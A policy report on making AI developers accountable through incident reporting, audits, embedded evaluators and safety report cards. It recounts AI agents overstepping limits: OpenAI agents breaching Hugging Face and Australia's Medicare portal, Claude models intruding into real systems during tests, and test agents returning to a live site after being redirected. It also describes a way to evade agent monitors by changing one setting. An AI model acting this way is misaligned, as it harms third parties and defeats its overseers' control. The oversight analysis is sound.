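Consumer Reports cites a federal investigation of two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise system. Ford learned of one crash from a social media post two weeks later, and of the other a month later, when investigators contacted the company. Ford's cars sent it data, but it had not set up the system to detect crashes. A company has to report a crash only after receiving notice of it, so Ford had no duty to report either crash until then.

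Such a rule rewards companies for not looking for crashes. Consumer Reports wants NHTSA to make any company that can monitor its cars responsible for finding their crashes. It had already complained in *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program* that the 2025 amendment did little about under-reporting.

The same change would matter for AI. Where OpenAI's monitors covered only 20% of samples, a duty to report only what the company notices would leave most of the activity unexamined. A law could instead require developers to search a minimum share of their agents' logs. A profile could then list that share beside the number of incidents, since four incidents found in 20% of the logs suggest a worse problem than four found in all of them.

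### Late reports on medical devices

The FDA's public database of medical device failures, MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience), is much larger and older. According to *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, manufacturers, distributors and hospitals must report suspected problems, while patients and doctors can choose to. Each record names the device and its manufacturer, describes the event and can include the manufacturer's comments. RAPS reports that more than 95% of the records come from manufacturers, so nearly all are companies' accounts of their own products.

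Manufacturers generally have 30 days to report after they learn of an event. Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025), in *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, compared the date on which each manufacturer said it had learned of an event with the date on which the agency received the report. They covered 4.4 million reports from September 2019 to December 2022. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* gives the results:

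- 71% of the reports arrived on time.
- 4.5% arrived between 31 and 180 days after the manufacturer learned of the event.
- 9.1% arrived after more than 180 days.
- 15.5% had missing or invalid dates.

Manufacturers are known to have filed about 600,000 reports late, including 1,004 reports of deaths. The press release gives a total of over 1.2 million, but that includes the 685,000 reports with unusable dates. Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports. Among reports with usable dates, 22.4% of those on the highest-risk devices were late, compared with 6.9% of those on the lowest-risk devices.

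A company that reports incidents late looks safer until its reports arrive. Suppose two companies each have ten incidents a month, and one reports them immediately while the other takes six months. At the end of the first year, the prompt company's profile shows 120 incidents and the slow one's shows 60. A profile could correct for this by showing when the company learned of each incident and when it filed the report, and by marking recent totals as incomplete. Everhart and colleagues could do their study only because the FDA collects both dates. But manufacturers themselves supply the date they learned of an incident, and may get it wrong or misstate it.

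Many failures never reach the database. *The Impact of COVID-19 on Medical Device Reporting and Investigation* cites a 1996 figure that as few as 0.5% of device errors were reported. That figure is too old to apply today, but the article's warning that report counts do not match event counts still holds.

Reports on software are especially scarce. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* found 215 reports on products classed as medical software from 2015 to 2019, compared with 5.1 million on all devices. According to *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, 5.2% of the AI devices cleared by July 2023 had any reported adverse event, while 5.8% had been recalled. So at least some recalled devices had no reported adverse event, which means that a device without one did not necessarily work properly.

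One likely reason is that an AI device can fail without anyone blaming it. A nurse sees when an infusion pump stops. But if software misses a tumor on a scan, the doctor may miss it too, and when the cancer appears a year later, people may not connect it with the software. Frontier models often fail in the same way, by giving a plausible wrong answer that the user accepts.

The form that companies fill in also affects how useful incident reports are. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined MAUDE reports on AI devices authorized from 2010 to 2023 and found much of the information missing, vague or misleading. The FDA designed the form for physical devices, and it has no place for what the article describes as the biggest risks, such as a model trained on data unlike the patients it is used on. A regulator that borrowed the form for AI agents would probably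 collect many reports that did not explain the failure.

### Hospitals that report more

Hospital reports provide the best evidence on whether incident counts track safety, because researchers can compare them with other measures of the same hospitals. England's National Health Service created a national reporting system in 2003, and its regulator used each hospital's reporting rate when judging safety. *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015) analyzed 5.9 million reports from 148 hospital organizations over ten years. About 70% described incidents that did no harm, and 0.9% described severe harm or death.

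The number of reports rose from about 67,000 in the first three years to nearly 1.1 million a year by 2013. The increase came largely from more hospitals joining the system and their staff becoming more willing to use it, not from a comparable rise in danger to patients.

Howell and colleagues then compared hospitals using data for 2011. The typical hospital had about six reports per 100 admissions. A hospital's reporting rate was unrelated to its death rate after adjustment for how ill its patients were (correlation −0.01). It was also unrelated to patient satisfaction.

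A survey of staff offered a better explanation of which hospitals reported more.

| What staff said | Correlation with the hospital's reporting rate |
|---|---|
| The hospital encourages reporting | 0.26 |
| It tells staff about incidents | 0.23 |
| Staff hear what changed as a result of reports | 0.20 |
| It keeps reports confidential | 0.17 |
| They had seen an incident in the last month | 0.09 (not statistically significant) |
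| It punishes people involved in incidents | −0.18 |

The way a hospital treated people who reported incidents predicted how many it reported, but the number of incidents staff said they saw hardly did. A high count may therefore mean that a hospital is open about incidents, and an inspector might worry more about one with very few reports. But all these relationships are weak, and the strongest accounts for only about 7% of the differences between hospitals. The study also does not show that hospitals with more reports are safer, and Howell and colleagues concluded that regulators should not use reporting rates to assess hospital safety.

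Reports of deaths were slightly more informative. Hospitals that reported more deaths also tended to have higher death rates, though the correlation (0.16) was of borderline statistical significance. Staff have less choice about whether to report a death than a harmless mistake, so the number of reported deaths depends less on their attitudes. An AI profile could separate severe incidents from minor ones and present only the severe ones as possible evidence of danger. Reports of minor incidents would be more useful for learning what goes wrong.

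The result on confidentiality is a problem for public profiles. Some staff at an AI developer may stop writing reports if they expect every one to appear on a website under the company's name. Publishing incidents without naming the employee who reported them would protect the employee but not the employer, and a worried employer can discourage reports without outsiders seeing it.

### Databases built from news reports

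General-purpose AI has no equivalent of NHTSA's downloads or MAUDE. The best-known public collections are the AI Incident Database, run by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative, and a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) says that both rely mainly on the news media and probably collect a small fraction of all cases.

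Anyone can send the AI Incident Database a published account of an incident, and editors decide whether to add it. The OECD's monitor uses software to pick incidents out of news coverage. Readers can look up a company in the AI Incident Database, which lists each system's alleged developer and alleged deployer separately. This is helpful because a shop that gives a chatbot bad instructions may be more to blame than the company that trained the model. The OECD's monitor has a keyword search, but searching for a company's name can also bring up stories that mention it only in passing.

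Journalists favor companies that readers recognize, so incident databases built from press reports are more likely to include a famous company's failures. Suppose a famous developer has 20 incidents and the press reports half of them, while an obscure one has 40 and the press reports a tenth. The databases would show ten incidents for the famous developer and four for the obscure one. Because journalists also like novelty, they will report the first AI agent to delete a company's files but may not report the fiftieth, so a problem can seem to fade as it becomes common.

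Relying on the press also puts candid developers at a disadvantage. When a developer publishes an account of its own failure, reporters write about it and the databases can add it, while a competitor that says nothing about a similar failure gets no entry. The databases are still valuable evidence that particular incidents happened, and Croxton and colleagues describe them as a source of public accountability, but they are not a sound basis for comparing companies.

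Croxton and colleagues proposed a voluntary federal hub for reporting incidents, which would cost $10–25 million a year. Companies, researchers and whistleblowers could report in confidence, and the public would see a less detailed version of some of the data. The hub would probably receive reports of incidents that never reach the press, but the promise of anonymity would limit what it could add to any one company's profile.

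### What the companies disclosed in 2026

In 2026, AI developers began to publish a fair number of accounts of their own incidents. Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026) that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by October 16. Most dated from May or June. Its agents may have misbehaved more often than usual in those months, or the company may have searched those months' records more thoroughly after agents broke into Hugging Face. The number of cases is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

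In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

In September, OpenAI promised to disclose safety incidents within six to twelve days, according to The Business Index's *OpenAI Gives Itself Six Days to Confess AI Safety Failures* (2026). How strict that promise is depends on when the clock starts. NHTSA's five-day deadline starts when a company receives an allegation of a crash from any source, whether or not the company has confirmed it. If a developer's clock started only after its own investigation had confirmed an incident, it could take months to disclose the incident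 and still keep its promise. OpenAI could also change the deadline, since it set the deadline itself. If OpenAI wrote the deadline into its safety framework, the deadline would probably become legally binding in California, where large developers must follow the frameworks they publish.

Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) says testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The company judged that the models had recklessly discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, and found no attempt at concealment. The four incidents do not include a similar case that UK government testers reported, so Anthropic's total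 depends partly on whether a profile counts incidents disclosed by others.

OpenAI's 19 cases and Anthropic's four are not a reliable measure of the relative danger of their agents. Anthropic's four are all intrusions into outside systems, while OpenAI's 19 cover several kinds of misbehavior. Each company decided for itself what to look for, how hard to look and what to publish. It is also unclear what counts as one case. About 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face attack, which most people would count as one incident, but a developer could reasonably count each separate intrusion.

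### Two accounts of one incident

On November 13, 2026, two small organizations published separate accounts of the same incident. In *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, Neely (2026) recounts that Trajectory Labs, which tests AI systems, gave agents an impossible task in October and told them never to give up. The agents tried to get answers that did not exist from the live website of Epoch AI, a research group. When Trajectory Labs redirected them to a copy of the site, they twice got back to the real one. Nobody was harmed, and no law required either organization to publish anything.

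Trajectory Labs described its own mistakes, including a gap in supervision while a manager was on medical leave. Epoch AI gave its own account and proposed that testers get consent beforehand, monitor tests while they run and report fully afterwards. Neely argues that each organization was more open because it knew the other would publish. He acknowledges that two reports are little evidence and that both organizations had reputational reasons to be candid.

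A second account of an incident lets readers compare the two and see what one of them left out. NHTSA stopped requiring duplicate reports of a crash because they added little information and sometimes caused confusion. But a second account is likely to be more useful for AI incidents, which leave less physical evidence than crashes do. A regulator could ask the victim or the tester for a report as well as the developer, and link the two reports as one incident to avoid counting it twice.

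Trajectory Labs wrote the instructions and ran the test, but another company trained the model that carried them out. If the incident appeared only on Trajectory Labs' profile, a customer who looked up the model's developer would not find it. It would be better to list it on both companies' profiles and state what each controlled, much as the AI Incident Database separates developers from deployers.

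### Reading one developer's count

The number of confirmed incidents on a developer's page is a minimum, provided that somebody has removed duplicates and false alarms. The safety institute's work on automated cars suggests that removing them can shorten a list considerably.

Estimating how many incidents a developer left unreported requires a second source. Suppose a developer reports 12 incidents in a year, while customers, testers and journalists independently discover 10, six of which the developer also reported. The developer reported 60% of the incidents that outsiders found. If it also reported 60% of the incidents they missed, there were about 20 incidents in all. Biologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by catching and marking some animals, then counting how many in a second catch are marked.

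With so few incidents, the estimate would be rough. It would probably also be too low, because dramatic failures are more likely both to be reported by the developer and to be noticed by outsiders, so the developer's true share may be below 60%. Still, a developer that had reported nine of the ten incidents before outsiders found them would deserve more trust than one that had reported two, even if the first had the longer list.

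Changes in incident counts over time are also hard to interpret. Suppose a developer has four incidents one year and eight the next. If its underlying rate had not changed and incidents occurred independently, at least eight of the 12 would fall in the second year about 19% of the time. Changes in customer numbers, monitoring or reporting rules could also raise or lower the count. NHTSA's 2025 amendment removed some minor crashes from the record, so a car company's total could have fallen that summer without any change in how its cars drove.

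The details of individual incidents are often more useful than the total number. A well-documented case can show that a developer left an agent unsupervised for a weekend, took three months to tell the victim, or had the same failure twice after announcing a fix. Readers can learn these things without an incident rate or a comparison with other companies. When a developer has no reported incidents, readers lack such details and have to ask how it looks for incidents and whether anyone outside the company has checked.

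## Audits and inspections of AI developers

Outside evaluators with only an ordinary customer's access can test how a model behaves, but they can't assess how well the company supervises its own agents, protects its models from theft or decides when a model is ready for release. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues therefore proposed auditing the whole company.

### What a full audit would cover

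The proposed audits would examine four kinds of risk:

- intentional misuse, such as a criminal using a model to plan a cyberattack
- unintended behavior, such as an agent permanently deleting important files
- failures of information security, such as the theft of a model or of customers' data
- harms that emerge as people interact with AI, such as emotional dependence or encouragement of self-harm

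Brundage and colleagues compared this list with the 300 latest entries in the AI Incident Database. The list covered every incident except those that involved other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars, or did little harm. The California and New York laws omit emotional dependence and similar harms, so an auditor who checked only compliance with those laws would not look for those harms.

The proposal focuses on the company because even an accurate audit of a model can leave people with a false impression of its developer. An auditor might test the public version of a model while staff use a riskier version with wider permissions. The company might loosen a filter a week after the test. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still help if other software breaks the request into harmless-looking steps. A company might protect its public service well but store its model weights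 carelessly, and a thief who copied the weights could run the model without the safeguards.

Auditors would examine a company's models and software, its computing hardware and its governance. They can use hardware records to find what the company has left out of its disclosures. If a large share of its chips were busy for two months and no model on the auditors' list accounts for the work, the list may be incomplete.

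### Four levels of assurance

The assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose differ in how much the auditor sees and how much it takes on trust.

| Level | Time and access | Reliance on the company's statements | What the auditor can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of one system, and a few internal documents | Accepts most of them | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in policies | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
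| 2. Moderate | Months; training log samples, incident records, interviews, a partial view of how models work | Uses them as a guide, but relies mainly on its own evidence | Negligence; selective reporting of test results | Problems in areas it did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
| 3. High | Years; full access to models, and authority to examine anything | Checks every important claim directly | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
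| 4. Very high | Continuous; several independent teams, tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections | Assumes the company may be cheating | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

A level 1 auditor might report that, in three weeks of tests, it found no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. A level 2 auditor might add that it had repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure.

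As in the Cloud Security Alliance's registry, a higher level means better evidence, not a safer company. A level 3 audit could show with high confidence that a developer's safeguards were poor. But companies would usually have a chance to fix problems before publication, so a favorable report may describe a company that was less safe when the auditors arrived. A profile should list what the company fixed during the audit.

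In January 2026, only level 1 was feasible. Brundage and colleagues expected level 2 to become feasible by mid-2026. They thought level 3 might follow in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon. They recommended level 1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They roughly estimated that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000–600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year.

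### What outside evaluators can see

At the start of 2026, evaluators rarely had more than a few weeks to test a model and sometimes had only days. They almost never saw training data or a model's inner workings. Companies often declined to promise not to train on the evaluators' questions, and such training could make the same test unreliable for the next model.

The public usually learned about outside testing from system cards, the reports that companies publish about new models. Some cards named the evaluators and described their findings, while others mentioned the testing only in general terms. Google DeepMind often did not name its evaluators. Without a name, readers cannot check whether an evaluator has business ties to the company or ask how it did the test.

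In March 2026, a staff member of Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent three weeks inside Anthropic trying to defeat the system that monitors the company's own agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "embedded assessment" for such work, in which evaluators get much the same access to systems, staff and documents as an employee. METR found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about, including one that a test of the model alone would have missed: the monitors covered only activity labeled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and changing a single setting removed the label.

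In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host embedded evaluators. Anthropic's arrangements have three tiers, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR is alone in the top tier. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that METR's six researchers at Anthropic work separately from colleagues who have other projects with the company. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo's terms, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes the limits on its access.

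| Evaluator | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Narrow reviews | Needs Anthropic's permission |
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with company laptops and much the same tools as Anthropic's risk staff; no customer data or legal advice, and usually no details of model architecture | METR decides; Anthropic can remove only a few agreed kinds of information |
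| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which staff they may question and can withhold information for security or commercial reasons | Apollo will publish two reports; OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |

Apollo's agreement also restricts what it can publish from conversations with OpenAI staff. If an engineer says, for example, that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo can report this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions.

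Interviews also depend on employees feeling free to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC story republished by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this, but either way, staff who fear dismissal will probably tell evaluators less.

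Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's agreements but argued that they fall short of the employee-like access its chief executive had promised. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI acknowledged METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed. "Assessed by METR" would therefore mean different things on OpenAI's profile and on Anthropic's.

### From silence to a full report

Charnock and colleagues describe four degrees of public disclosure for embedded assessments.

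| What becomes public | What it lets outsiders judge |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing, not even that an assessment took place |
| A statement that it took place, with its purpose and dates | Whether the company admitted evaluators, but not what they found |
| A summary of the scope, access, main findings and recommendations | Which problems the evaluators found, but not whether the evidence supports them |
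| A detailed report with methods, evidence and open questions | Whether the conclusions follow, and whether the company's response is adequate |

Companies may be less willing to take part if evaluators publish more. One compromise is an exit clause, which lets the developer block publication of the findings but still requires it to disclose that the assessment took place. Suppose evaluators complete ten assessments, four of them unfavorable, and the developers block those four. Readers would see six favorable reports and four notices that an assessment took place, and could reasonably suspect that the blocked findings were unfavorable. Without the disclosure requirement, readers would see only the six favorable reports.

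Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every three months. Evaluators would control the text, and the developer could remove only narrowly defined sensitive information. The evaluators would state whether any removal affected their conclusions, and the developer would publish its plans for each recommendation. The developer's board would hear about serious problems that remained unsolved, and so would the government if the board failed to act.

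### Six days at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face breach, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August 2026 conducting an investigation. They published their findings on August 26 in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

OpenAI set the period that investigators could examine, the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the records they reviewed dated from the last seven. According to Mission Local, OpenAI has acknowledged that it detected irregular activity as early as May, before that period began, so the investigation could not establish what the company knew before the breach or how it responded.

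The two sides agreed on seven questions. They covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and why, whether they concealed their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI asked for the question about the test. The investigators agreed to leave out everything else, including:

- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked
- how far the security breach extended
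- how well OpenAI investigated the incident, and whether its planned repairs would work
- whether the incident was part of a wider pattern
- how training had produced the behavior

METR had wanted more. Its proposal for independent root cause investigations includes finding out which safeguards were active, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

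Within these limits, OpenAI was fairly open. It extended the visit from two days to six, shared about 1,300 records of individual agents' work and let the investigators question nine researchers in depth. The investigators could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also withdrawn from its own researchers. They had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, to analyze it. Wijk and colleagues did not catch the model lying, but were not confident they would have noticed.

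OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report noted it. They took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They stood by their conclusions but acknowledged that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected some drafting and redaction decisions.

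A profile that recorded only "independently investigated" would suggest that outsiders had judged OpenAI's conduct, when they had judged the conduct of its agents. A customer might conclude that somebody had checked the safeguards and repairs, which probably matter most in deciding whether to trust the company now.

### What public authorities can demand

In other industries, the company does not decide whether inspectors get access. Charnock and colleagues note that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two inspectors at every US nuclear plant, and that federal examiners are permanently present at the largest banks. Anthropic has compared METR's role to that of bank examiners but admits the comparison is imperfect. Anthropic offered METR access voluntarily, whereas a bank cannot end its examiners' access.

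The EU's AI Office comes closest to having such powers over frontier developers. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents from a company. If those are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can ask for the source code. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that refuse. But these powers do not extend to inspecting the company's offices. The Act also does not require the AI Office to publish its evaluations, so even a thorough one might add nothing to a public profile.

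The UK set up its AI Security Institute (AISI) without legal power to demand access to models, so the institute has relied on companies' cooperation. AISI tests whether models could help people cause harm, how models affect society and what they can do on their own. It has more than 100 technical staff, and Brundage and colleagues found that it published more about its methods and findings than other government testers, though still a limited amount. Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has fewer resources but has also tested unreleased models with their developers' consent.

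Both institutes have published findings on named companies. In late 2024, they released joint test results for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In 2025, the US center published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The center did not need DeepSeek's permission because anyone can download the models' weights. These reports belong on a developer's profile, but they mainly describe what its models can do and do not show whether it follows its safety framework.

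Other US authorities can compel companies to produce records, usually after something has gone wrong. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has opened an investigation of the whole industry, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Members of Congress have asked OpenAI for key records of the Hugging Face breach, with little success, Mission Local reports. Congressional committees can issue subpoenas, but a letter from individual members is not legally binding.

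Such inquiries are a poor substitute for routine inspection. A company that knows an inspector may arrive at any time has a reason to keep its monitors running continuously. Inspectors already make unannounced visits to food factories and nuclear sites. An AI developer might need some notice to protect its secrets, but an authority could agree on security arrangements in advance without revealing the date of the visit.

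### Who pays and chooses the auditor

Charities and the developers themselves pay for most outside assessments of frontier AI. An auditor paid by the developer has a conflict of interest, especially if it also sells the developer other services. Before the energy company Enron collapsed, it paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture for an embedded evaluation, although the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

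Auditors in other fields often treat a client as a threat to their independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of their income. AI auditors would find it hard to stay under these limits because there are so few frontier developers. An auditor that worked only for seven developers and earned the same from each would get about 14% of its income from each, which is over the 10% limit and just under the 15% limit.

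Insurers, large customers or a regulator could pay instead. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, would help start. Two level 2 audits a year for seven companies, at about $1 million each, would cost about $14 million. That would be 0.4% of the companies' combined revenue even if each had annual revenue of only $500 million, the threshold for a large developer in New York.

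A common fund would not help much if each developer could still choose its auditor, as Illinois will allow. An independent body could both assign and pay auditors, as researchers did in the Gujarat pollution trial. Brundage and colleagues want a body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation for poor work, modeled on the one that oversees US financial auditors. They also want waiting periods before staff move between auditors and developers.

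Evaluators still depend on developers for access. METR took no fee from OpenAI, but its researchers worried that a harsh report might make companies less willing to give outsiders access. Only a legal right of access, or a long contract that the developer cannot cancel over an unwelcome finding, would remove that worry.

### When a finding expires

Brundage and colleagues want every audit conclusion to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how people access the model. If one of these changed materially, the conclusion would be downgraded automatically until an auditor reviewed it. Specialists have not yet agreed on how large a change must be to count as material.

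Findings could go out of date quickly. Suppose a developer changes its systems every week, and each week's changes have a 5% chance of invalidating a given finding. The finding would have a 51% chance of still being valid after three months and 7% after a year. On these invented figures, a yearly audit would be unreliable for most of the year, and quarterly would be about the minimum frequency for reports.

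Outsiders can detect some changes to public models automatically, but only the developer knows when it has changed an internal monitor. Each finding should therefore also have a fixed expiry date, so that it lapses even if the developer fails to report a change.

### What each entry must state

Readers can't tell from a label such as "audited" what the auditor examined, how much it saw or whether the result still applies. The table shows how a profile could provide this information for the investigation at OpenAI.

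| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scope | Behavior of OpenAI's agents from June 26 to July 13, 2026; seven agreed questions |
| Not examined | Safeguards, extent of the breach, OpenAI's own investigation and repairs, any wider pattern, causes in training |
| Access | About 1,300 agent records and interviews with nine researchers; could not run the main model |
| Assurance level | At most level 1, because the work was brief and covered one incident, despite the detailed records |
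| Dates | Six days on site between July 29 and August 16, 2026; published August 26 |
| Conflicts of interest | No fee; about $400,000 of free model access; METR relies on good relations with developers |
| Control over publication | OpenAI could remove non-public information; the investigators described important removals |
| Changes that void it | None for the account of the incident; any new model or change in safeguards for conclusions about OpenAI's current agents |

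The entry about changes has two parts because a judgment about present safety eventually goes out of date, even when an account of a past event remains accurate. OpenAI has already withdrawn the main model involved, so the investigation remains a record of what happened in July but is only weak evidence about the agents OpenAI runs today.

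## Report cards that grade AI companies

The private groups that grade AI companies do not need the companies' permission, because they rely mainly on what the companies publish and how their public models behave.

### Nine companies before a panel

The broadest report card is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute's staff collected evidence until June 3, 2026, from company documents, benchmark results, news reports and a 35-question survey. Five of the nine companies answered the survey. The staff sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts gave letter grades in the domains they knew best and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain grades with equal weight.

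On this scale, an A+ is worth 4.3, a C is worth 2.0 and an F is worth 0.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
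| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Existential safety covers plans for controlling future AI systems that match or exceed human abilities.

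The order of the top four hardly depends on the domain weights. OpenAI's letter grades are at least as good as Google DeepMind's in every domain, and Google DeepMind's are better than Meta's in every domain. The weights matter more lower down. For example, based on letter grades, xAI would rank fifth instead of seventh without the current harms domain. Z.ai's 0.01 lead over Alibaba is meaningless, especially since Alibaba's letter grades are as good or better in all six domains.

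Readers can't tell how much the reviewers agreed, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. An A and an F would average to a C, just as two Cs would. The published comments show some differences. For example, some reviewers found little to evaluate about governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers at these companies.

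The reviewers' freedom to choose weights probably matters most for the current harms grade, which combines benchmark scores with lawsuits, incidents and military work. Suppose a reviewer thinks a company deserves an A for benchmarks and an F for everything else. The company gets a B if benchmarks count for three-quarters of the grade and a D if they count for a quarter.

The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also finds it hard to distinguish poor safety from poor disclosure. The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. xAI, which had answered in every earlier edition, did not answer this time and fell from fourth to seventh. Not answering may have lowered a company's score, or companies that care less about safety may also be less willing to answer surveys.

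The institute has also long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and several reviewers share its concerns, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. Another is whether the company completed the institute's survey. A company could reasonably say that the first indicator measures its political views and the second measures its cooperation with the institute.

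Mistral told Axios that the index penalizes companies with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and that its customers can add the safety controls they need. That may explain some of Mistral's low marks, but not its lack of a safety framework. The company had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish one.

OpenAI led the risk assessment domain, yet within weeks of the June cutoff its agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. One breach does not prove the grade wrong, but the institute's written comments were more informative than the grade. In them, the institute warned that outside testing of OpenAI's model had finished only after a period of broad internal use.

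### What the safety frameworks commit companies to

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded only the frameworks that 12 companies had published. The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, based their 65 weighted criteria on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On each criterion, a framework could score from 0% for not mentioning the subject to 100% for meeting the highest standard. A firm promise scored higher than a statement that the company "may" do something.

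Anthropic had the highest overall score at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere had the lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their standard is aspirational, since other industries have had decades to develop these practices. But they calculated that a company copying the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so much of the gap comes from practices that at least one competitor has already promised.

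Scores for transparency about test results ranged from 0% to 77%. Anthropic scored highest because it promised to share summaries with the public and to tell the US government if a model needed stronger protection. All 12 companies scored zero on another criterion because none promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. Anthropic's later agreement with METR gives METR most of that freedom, so a company's contracts may grant evaluators rights that its framework doesn't promise.

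The study gives its four areas of risk management equal weight, and the ranking depends on that choice. If governance were left out, OpenAI would lead Anthropic by about 33% to 29%, and G42, an Emirati company, would fall from third to fifth. The study discloses that SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework. A company that gets help from its grader is likely to produce a document that suits the grader's criteria, though this does not show that the scoring was biased.

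One researcher scored three of the areas and another scored governance, and two others then checked the results. The study does not report how often the researchers agreed, but it publishes the reasoning for all 780 scores, so a company or critic can challenge any of them.

### Promises that became weaker

The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger limits. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Reviewers called this a "moving goalpost", and one thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

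Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions of some frameworks, which shows how such changes happen.

| Framework | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, February to August 2025 | Would notify law enforcement immediately | May notify law enforcement |
| xAI, February to August 2025 | Outside teams would test safeguards | May show outside teams unredacted documents |
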